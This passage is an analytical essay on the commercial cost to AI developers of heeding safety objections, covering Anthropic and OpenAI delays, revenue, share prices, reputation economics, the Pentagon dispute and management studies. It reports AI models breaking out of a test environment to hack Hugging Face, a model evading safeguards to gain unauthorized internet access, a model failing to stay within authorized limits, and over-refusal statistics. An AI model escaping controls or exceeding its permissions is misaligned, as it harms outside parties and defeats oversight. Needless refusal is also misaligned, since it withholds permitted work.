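The revenue figures don't show an obvious penalty either. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article for investors, gives these figures for Anthropic, the last of which is unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
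|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | n/a |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 147% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's sales grew fastest in the spring, when customers couldn't buy its best model, and slowed after it went on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other explanations for the slowdown. Users disliked three of the company's Opus models, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's brand and its dispute with the Pentagon may have affected sales too.

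Holding back could still have hurt Anthropic later, because rivals may have caught up during the spring and made Mythos stand out less when it finally went on sale. But Anthropic's revenue grew almost as fast in the third quarter as OpenAI's, which rose by about 50%, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Anthropic started from a larger base and added $5.4 billion, compared with OpenAI's $3.3 billion. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also held back during that quarter.

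### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on August 18, and it restarted that run ten days later.

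Customers hardly seem to have noticed OpenAI's August pause, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented as helping a competitor. OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September and its sales surged. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand was so strong that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it lacked computing power. Sales at that point depended on how many customers OpenAI could serve, so any effect of the pause would be hard to see in them.

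OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training, and the added monitoring continued after the pause. tbreak reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. In an essay published on November 30, OpenAI said it had acted "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report on the essay, says it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

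Both pauses followed breaches, so OpenAI needed some of the time for repairs regardless of how cautious it was. Only the rest of the time was due to caution, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how long that was.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the case of the imaginary company whose model deleted backups. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, over safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI's next release was GPT-6.2 in November, so it gave up whatever GPT-6.1 would have earned in the meantime, minus the cost of any trouble the model would have caused.

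Its rivals kept releasing models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google models in seven weeks. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced the last of them on November 18. Meta released Muse Wonder, which took fourth place in Arena's text ranking behind three Google models, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a model in the top four. But the gaps were small. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which had led the ranking in late September, scored 19 points below Google's best model. By the usual formula for such scores, voters would prefer the Google model's answer about 53% of the time.

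Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a set of tests, ranked the models differently. In mid-November its index placed Google's newest model third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The two companies that had held back were ahead of Google on one independent ranking and behind it on the other, so it is hard to argue that caution had made their models much less capable by then.

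OpenAI's revenue gives more reason to suspect a penalty for holding back. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, puts the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same two months later. That was nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed GPT-6.2's lackluster debut.

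Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on OpenAI's finances, infers that the forecast was around $62 billion, leaving a gap of about $12 billion a year. It also describes data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models there rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers are only a small part of the market, but the pattern is consistent with the revenue figures.

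If the pauses made GPT-6.2 a worse product, they could have caused some or even all of that gap of about $1 billion a month. They caused none of it if customers would have disliked the model anyway, or if customers left because Google offered something cheaper. The timing fits all three explanations equally well. OpenAI's high score on Artificial Analysis' index suggests that customers were disappointed by something other than a simple lack of ability.

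### The training run that Anthropic postponed

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in building a large model, when it learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote there that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security for its model and better control over how the model behaves. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

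*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety work. This could slow its progress even after training starts, because those people won't be working on the new model's abilities. But *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time but not most of it.

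Another of Anthropic's promises may delay it as much. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such waits to an existing forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days. If a similar figure applied to one company waiting alone, its two-week waits would set it back about five weeks in total.

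It is too early to see any effect of the postponement on Anthropic's sales. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and the postponed model would not have reached customers for some time even if training had begun on schedule. Any penalty would appear in 2027, during the period when customers would otherwise have had the new model.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic had been slowed. If so, Anthropic may have lost almost no ground to its closest competitor, while both lost several weeks to Google and Meta.

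Some people doubt the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips to refine them, as it would have done anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have lost little by waiting the six weeks.

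The best evidence that a developer delayed its work is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches quotes Anthropic as telling investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to better protect the model against theft. Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Since a company can face legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, even Tech Trenches accepts that the delay happened.

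This evidence falls well short of showing how much the delay set the company back. A prospectus lists possible risks whether or not they are likely, so the warning about slower gains is not a forecast. The change of date also doesn't prove that the company would otherwise have been ready in November. To find out, an outsider would need to see the schedule as it stood before the decision and a record of how the chips were used between November and January.

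Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, who might be able to check. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given such evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their trade secrets.

### Did investors reward the delay?

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. The timing suggests that the shares did not rise because investors thought caution was good for business.

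| New York time, November 30 | Rise since Friday's close | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 8:53 a.m. | More than 3% | Axios had not yet published its first report on the delay |
| 9:30 a.m. | 5.3% | Axios had reported the delay about 20 minutes earlier |
| 12:50 p.m. | 10.5% | AI shares in general were recovering |
| 4:00 p.m. | 15.9% | Index funds had to buy by the close |

The last row refers to MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds copy. MSCI was about to add Anthropic, so those funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Investors had known about the addition since at least November 20, when 东方财富网's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026) reported it, and some had probably bought early to sell to the funds. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked the index change to both a rise of about 11% the Friday before and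 the early gain on Monday.

A standard way to isolate the effect of news on a share price is to subtract the market's movement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, which leaves about 14 percentage points of Anthropic's rise unexplained. But *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists other possible causes, including rumors that November's sales had beaten expectations. Investors who had read the prospectus also already knew about a delay of more than a month, so the news for them was mainly that it would last at least six weeks and that Amodei wanted laws to slow rivals as well.

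The shares had also been volatile, first trading at $111.50 on November 19 and falling as low as $73.85 six days later. *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (finanzen.at, 2026) describes the rise on November 30 as part of a rebound in AI stocks. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the shares rose a further 8.3% three days later, when the Nasdaq exchange said it would add Anthropic to another large index.

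Investors evidently didn't think the delay was a disaster, but nobody can tell from the price whether they thought it was good, harmless or slightly bad for Anthropic.

### How large a penalty?

These companies typically gave up between a few weeks and a few months of progress or sales. None lost its place among the leading developers as a result, and none came close to losing its power to decide. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale in November 2026, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Rivals did gain ground while these companies waited, which supports the premise that heeding objections sets a developer back and that its competitors aren't always set back as much. The cases offer little support for the further claim that developers who heed objections are then displaced.

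These cases are a weak test of that claim, though. All the companies were rich or had rich backers, most of the delays were short, and each company mostly kept selling other products in the meantime. A delay that Google would hardly notice could ruin a small developer with one product and three months of cash. Selection against caution concerns developers that stop every time they receive a serious objection, for years on end, and no developer in this record has done that.

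None of the cases shows what would have happened if the company had gone ahead. Anthropic's revenue was about $11 billion from the start of February to the end of May 2026, assuming it was spread evenly within each quarter. If putting Mythos on general sale would have added a tenth to that, the delay cost about $1.1 billion. The true cost could be lower, because Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve the extra customers, or higher, because it might have won customers who would have stayed for years.

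Any harm that holding back prevented is just as uncertain. An earlier release might have helped criminals break into hospitals, or it might have done no harm because they couldn't get past existing safeguards. GPT-6.1 might have caused another incident like the one in July, and OpenAI might have had to withdraw it within a week.

A company could make its next delay easier to judge by first writing down how much it expects to sell without the delay and when it expects rivals to release their models. Those forecasts could be wrong, but the company would have made them before it had a reason to overstate or understate the cost of the delay.

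## When a reputation for safety wins customers

A developer that holds back a model loses sales while it waits. It may recover some of that revenue later if the delay persuades customers to trust it and they pay more, buy more or stay longer as a result. Trust matters because customers can't check most of what they want to know. A hospital can compare prices and try a model on a few tasks, but it can't see whether the developer ignored a warning about deleted backups.

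### Why a trusted seller keeps its standards

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) explains how such buyers can get good quality even without courts or regulators. They pay a trusted seller more than the product costs to make. The seller could make a quick profit by lowering the quality at the same price, but it would lose the extra income once buyers noticed. It keeps its standards as long as that income is worth more than the quick profit. A seller whose price barely covers its costs has little to lose, so a very low price can make buyers suspicious.

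Let *m* be the *reputation premium*, the extra profit a company earns each year because buyers trust it, after paying for its precautions. Let *s* be what it would save each year by cutting corners, *T* the number of years before buyers found out, and *r* the rate at which it discounts future money. If it keeps its standards, it earns *m* every year, which is worth *m*/*r* today. If it cuts corners, it earns *m* + *s* until buyers find out and nothing extra afterwards, which is worth

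$$\frac{(m+s)(1-e^{-rT})}{r}$$

Keeping its standards is at least as profitable when

$$m \ge s \times (e^{rT}-1)$$

Suppose a company would gain $100 million a year by ignoring its AI adviser's objections, including the profit from releasing its models sooner. At a discount rate of 20%, it would need a premium from buyers of $22 million a year to make up for heeding them if buyers would find out after one year, and $172 million a year if they would find out after five. The table also includes cases where buyers never find out, or find out and soon forgive.

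| Time until buyers find out | Premium needed if they always find out and never forgive | If they find out only half the time | If they always find out but forgive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2 million | $103 million | $9 million |
| One year | $22 million | $144 million | $122 million |
| Five years | $172 million | $444 million | $948 million |

The share of cut corners that buyers discover matters, as well as how quickly they discover them. If half never come to light, the premium buyers pay for safety has to exceed the whole saving from cutting corners, even when buyers learn of the other half within a month.

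Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains why rivals may not eliminate the premium by offering the same quality for less. A new seller has to offer good products cheaply until buyers learn that they are good, and its later premium repays that early loss. At a 20% discount rate, a company that spent $300 million earning its customers' trust needs a premium of $60 million a year to break even. So a company may have good reason to protect its reputation even if building one was no better an investment than any other.

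### What airlines lose after a crash

Airlines are a good test of whether a reputation for safety wins customers, because crashes are widely reported within hours and public investigators usually establish the cause. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that an American airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average after a crash, much less than the crash cost society. They found little sign that passengers avoided an airline after a crash in the years before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs afterwards.

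Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated airline crashes by cause in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989). Airlines lost stock market value when they were at fault, but not detectably when they weren't. Part of the loss came from higher insurance premiums, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed the rest to damaged reputation.

ValuJet suffered much more. One of its planes crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, and regulators grounded the airline for about three months. The following year it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran. A company that changes its name can escape part of the penalty the theory relies on.

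Losing even 1% of its market value could matter a great deal to a very valuable developer. At its November 2026 IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and other claims on shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). One percent of that is $15 billion. A delay that costs $1.1 billion, our rough estimate for holding back Mythos, would pay for itself if it removed about a 7% chance of such a loss.

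That calculation may overstate AI developers' incentive to be safe, because investigators rarely establish in public what went wrong inside an AI company. Insurance may also do less to encourage safety, because insurers can't charge careless companies more for a risk they don't cover. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

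### Do AI customers pay for safety?

The AI industry's closest equivalent to a plane crash came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other services. The public learned of the attack within weeks, yet OpenAI's sales surged when it launched GPT-6 in September. This suggests that customers cared much more about the new model than about the attack.

They may have had a selfish reason, since the hacked companies were outsiders and a customer who buys a model to write software loses nothing when it attacks someone else. If the models had wiped customers' own records, sales might have suffered much more. Reputation is therefore weakest at preventing harm to outsiders, which a company already undercounts when it decides whether to heed an objection.

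Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). A reputation for caution is therefore compatible with rapid growth, but customers may have come for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

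In June 2026, PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, estimated that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers were paying over $1 million a year. It also estimated the company's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending 40% more in total, even counting those who had left. This could be because customers trust Anthropic, or because they find the model useful and would have to rebuild their software to leave.

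According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude spreads inside companies because people find it useful. In passages quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), individuals who find Claude valuable recommend it at work, and then their teams and eventually whole organizations adopt it. The prospectus treats safety more clearly as a source of possible losses. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage the brand and the business. Klein and Leffler's theory depends on companies having this fear, but we can't tell from a warning in a prospectus how much money is at stake.

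Survey results can be misleading here because buyers use "safety" to mean several things. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, businesses that had switched AI models mentioned security and safety about as often as price or performance. But a bank that wants its data kept private may not care whether the developer held back a dangerous model for a month.

A choice experiment could separate these motives. Researchers would show buyers pairs of offers that differ in price, ability, reliability, data protection and safety record, and calculate from many choices what each feature is worth to them. For example, one model might cost $100 and another, identical except that it has passed an outside safety audit, might cost $103. If buyers split evenly between the two, the audit is worth $3 to them. Data from real contracts would be better evidence, because people spend hypothetical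 money more freely than real money.

Anthropic might not need a large premium. Suppose it could gain $1.1 billion a year by skipping delays like the one for Mythos. If customers always found out within a year and never forgave it, a premium of about $240 million a year would be enough to make skipping them unprofitable. That is 0.4% of a year's sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If customers took five years to find out, the premium would have to be $1.9 billion a year, or nearly 3% of sales.

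Investors' decisions are another piece of indirect evidence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public benefit as well as profit. A trust with no financial stake in it chooses four of its seven directors, and the company's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. People who bought its shares therefore knew that they couldn't force it to put speed first.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, up from an offer price of $83, although American stock indexes hit seven-month lows that day. But nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the company had ordinary directors and had made no promise to hold back. Investors may have liked the promise, or disliked it and bought for the growth. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus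 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be an odd choice if Anthropic thought investors would pay extra for caution.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the clearest case of a developer refusing a powerful customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract unless the company dropped these restrictions, and it refused. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

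On March 3, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain as a national security risk. He relied on a provision of the federal law governing the armed forces and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The 2018 act also covers subcontractors, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems and from their deliveries to the government.

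Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026), a federal court in California ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. According to Steptoe, the court held that the armed forces law applies only to a supplier with a bad motive, and found that Anthropic had none.

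On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 act. The majority thought the act required only a reasonable judgment that a risk existed, whatever the supplier intended. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this act, too, required a hostile motive.

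Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon almost unlimited power over contractors and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports the company's complaint that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

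Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal question. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

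The direct loss of government business looks small. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of third-quarter revenue would be about $170 million, far less than the growth in sales that quarter. But because the figure reflects revenue after a ban, it doesn't show how much government business the company would have won without one. It also leaves out contractors that stopped buying Claude.

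Anthropic has more revenue at risk from other customers than from the government. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic. Both are big Pentagon suppliers. They can still use Claude outside government work, but if the dispute had made them leave altogether, Anthropic would have lost about twenty times as much as it could have lost from government contracts alone. According to the prospectus, the dispute may lead customers to postpone purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

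Some people seem to have chosen Claude because of the dispute. CNBC reported that Claude became the top free app in Apple's American app store at the end of February. A week of free publicity may explain some of those downloads, and someone who downloads a free app may never pay for it. The dispute didn't stop investors from paying more for the company. WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reports a valuation of $965 billion in May, higher than OpenAI's $852 billion in March.

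An analyst could estimate the lost sales by comparing customers with Pentagon contracts to similar customers without them, before and after March 3. If the first group's spending on Claude grew by 40% over six months and the second group's by 100%, most of the gap would probably be due to the ban. The gap would not show that contractors disliked Anthropic's restrictions, since the Pentagon had given them no choice. To measure how customers reacted to the restrictions, the analyst would have to look at companies that do no government work and had heard about the dispute. But a company drawn to Claude by Anthropic's stand on surveillance would have learned little from it about whether Claude deletes backups.

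### When caution puts customers off

The Pentagon saw Claude's refusals as a defect. Other customers often do too, especially when the request is harmless. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and advertised that the new ones did so less, which suggests that customers didn't want those refusals.

Unnecessary refusals matter more as models take on longer jobs. A model that wrongly refuses one harmless step in 100 will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step jobs. At one in 1,000, the figure falls to about 10%. As with an adviser's objections, a company can reduce unnecessary refusals by improving accuracy, without giving up caution where it is needed.

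A developer can also annoy people by being candid about danger. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI. Candor also won Anthropic allies, or at least didn't drive them away. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) lists a former CIA director, other former security officials and Catholic theologians among the supporters of a rehearing. But the government that had blacklisted the company could also block its sales. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Mint's report doesn't link the restrictions to the Pentagon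 dispute, but they show how much damage an unfriendly government could do.

Warnings can also create legal risk. Moran reports that advocacy organizations are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that has publicly described a danger will find it hard to deny knowing about it. For the same reason, its lawyers may not want an AI adviser to put objections in writing, especially ones the company then overrules.

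Careful companies may also lose trust because of what careless ones do. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal studied stock prices after crashes and found signs that some passengers switched to rival airlines while others flew less with any airline. If a disaster at one AI company made customers wary of all of them, a careful company could lose its premium.

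In the formula, that danger works like a higher discount rate, because a company will give up less to protect a reputation it expects to lose sooner. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone else's scandal destroys customers' trust in the whole industry. The premium needed to keep a company spending $100 million a year on precautions then rises from $22 million to $35 million if buyers would find out about cuts after one year, and from $172 million to $348 million if they would take five.

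Careless companies can talk about safety as easily as careful ones. When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A careless chief executive could have made the same promise. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is better evidence because it put business at risk. Letting outsiders inspect the company may be better still, because customers would learn of broken promises sooner. If inspections cut that delay from five years to one, the company needs only about an eighth of the premium it otherwise would to make keeping its word worthwhile.

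### Staff, and the race to the top

A safety reputation can also help a company hire. If 1,000 researchers would each accept $300,000 a year less to work for a developer they consider responsible, that developer saves $300 million a year, even if its customers don't care about safety. Staff are also harder to fool than customers because they notice sooner when a company starts cutting corners.

There is some sign that a reputation for safety helps a firm attract and keep staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. But Anthropic's growth, its research or the likely value of its shares may have attracted them instead. The months after Anthropic's stock market debut should provide a better test, because money is a less likely explanation if staff stay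 once they are free to sell their shares. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "race to the top," in which one developer shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. For this to work, the developer has to gain from its reputation, and rivals have to believe that caution caused its success and copy the caution itself rather than the advertising.

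If competitors become equally trusted, the first company loses some of its advantage. A hospital that can choose among five trustworthy developers has no reason to pay one of them more than the others. Each developer could still lose business by cutting corners, if customers would notice and leave. The industry as a whole may be safer, but the first company will have paid for a benefit that everyone shares.

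Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. In the same essay, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would need government support. Anthropic has since postponed a training run without waiting for such an agreement. Customers will have to decide whether the delay matters to them when the model goes on sale.

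## Well-advised firms against fast ones in other industries

AI developers have been competing for only a few years, and most of their delays are too recent to have decided which firms succeed or fail. Other industries have longer records, including companies that went bankrupt or lost their independence. The advisers in those industries were colleagues and consultants, so the records can show what happens to companies that take advice, but not how good an AI's advice would be.

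### Eight computer companies

In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), Eisenhardt studied eight makers of small computers in 1984 and 1985, soon after IBM entered the market. Her team interviewed 53 people, including each company's entire top management, and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each company, such as whether to develop a new product. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting, until the managers committed themselves to act.

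Four companies took six weeks to four months to make each decision, and the other four took six to 18 months. The fast companies took more advice than the slow ones, the opposite of what we would expect if advice slowed companies down. They also compared two to four options at once, while the slow companies never considered more than two, and three of them considered their options one at a time. The fast companies tracked current facts such as orders, cash and rivals' moves more closely.

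Every fast company had at least one experienced counselor, someone the chief executive consulted about the whole business. When the chief executive of one company, which Eisenhardt calls Triumph, found nobody suitable on his team, he hired a 55-year-old former chief executive he had known for about 15 years. Three of the slow companies had no counselor, and the fourth relied on two executives in their early thirties.

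Sales were rising at all four fast companies and at none of the slow ones. Within a year or so, one slow company had gone bankrupt and another had lost 30% of its sales. But in 1984 two of the fast companies were losing more money, relative to their sales, than any of the slow ones. Eisenhardt calls the link between speed and performance tenuous. She found her patterns by searching through these eight companies, so the same companies can't be used to test those patterns.

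Success may also have sped up the decisions. When Zap, one of the fast companies, needed cash, it could choose among an alliance, a bank loan, venture capital and a sale of shares, while a company that nobody wants to lend to has fewer options to compare.

### How more advice can take less time

At Alpha, a slow company, the chief executive worked alone for most of a year on a plan for an IBM-compatible computer. When he presented it, his whole team opposed it because they thought it would overextend the company. With a deadline approaching, he chose a different product without consulting anyone. If he had asked for objections in the first month, he could have dropped the first plan much sooner.

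Comparing several options at once also saves time when one of them falls through. When Zap's preferred partner left the negotiations, its chief executive quickly made a deal with his second choice. Presidential, another slow company, spent nine months on a single option, and when that fell through, its managers needed five more months to find another.

Suppose each option takes three months to examine and has a 50% chance of falling through. A company that examines options one at a time needs six months on average to find one that works. If it examines four at once, it needs 3.2 months but does about twice as much work, examining an average of 4.3 options instead of two. An AI adviser could do much of that work at little expense, but it can't make a bank say yes any sooner.

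The fast companies also had a rule for settling disagreements. Everyone tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager whose department was most affected. Presidential waited for everyone to agree, which gave each manager a veto. Its argument over a new product ended only when several opponents left the company. Under the fast companies' rule, managers can object freely because a single objection can't block a plan forever. But the rule also lets the chief executive quickly overrule an objection that is correct.

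Some advice did slow these companies down. Omicron's managers spent about six months forecasting technical trends while still deciding whether to change strategy. An AI adviser that recommends a long study of where the market is heading could delay a company in the same way.

### What larger studies found

Later research partly supports this. In 1991, Judge and Miller found that companies that considered many alternatives at once decided faster, whatever their industry, but that faster decisions went with better performance only in fast-changing industries. In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003), Baum and Wally used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and reported a more general link between speed and later growth and profit.

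*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined 127 studies and found that decision speed had a modest overall effect of 0.21 on performance, though the effect varied with the setting and the research method. If that figure is a correlation, as is usual in such reviews, the faster of two companies picked at random would perform better about 57% of the time. The effect of responding quickly to competitors was only 0.10. A separate review, *Consequences of new product development speed*, also found that the benefits of speed shrank or vanished under some research methods and in some settings.

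A company does not necessarily gain speed by refusing advice. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) studied one major decision at each of 117 British firms. One senior manager described how the firm made the decision, and another rated how well it turned out. Firms that gathered and analyzed more information were no slower (the correlation with speed was 0.01), and the second manager rated their decisions higher (a correlation of 0.35). Speed alone had no statistically significant correlation with quality.

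Shepherd and colleagues think the value of speed depends largely on how easily a firm can recover from mistakes in its market. A firm can correct a hasty mistake in a growing market with weak competition, but a single mistake may put it out of business in a hostile one. This complicates the usual advice to move fast when everything is changing, because a fast-changing market can also be hostile. Market conditions may also help explain the link between speed and success, since Baum and Wally found that executives decided faster in easier markets, where companies tend to grow anyway.

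Some studies found that haste did harm. Shepherd and colleagues cite work by Daniel Forbes in which new firms that made fast decisions were less likely to survive. For *The speed trap* (2002), Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning observed an internet start-up for 19 months and concluded that a company's emphasis on speed can create the need for more speed. The start-up made decisions faster and faster until it went bankrupt. This was only one company, however, and many other internet start-ups folded in the same period.

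A new venture might run a cheap early trial instead of seeking careful advice, but Jin (2023), in *Knowledge Problems and Entrepreneurial Strategy*, warns that the first people to try a product may not resemble the mainstream customers a company eventually needs. Jin's simulations and review of earlier studies suggest that thorough methods sometimes beat fast ones, depending on the venture's resources and market. Larger companies may also benefit from a deliberate process. Yang and colleagues surveyed 262 chief executives who had attended Harvard Business School and found that those who made strategy in a more structured way ran larger companies whose workforces were growing faster. But large companies may simply need more structure.

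### Waymo and Cruise

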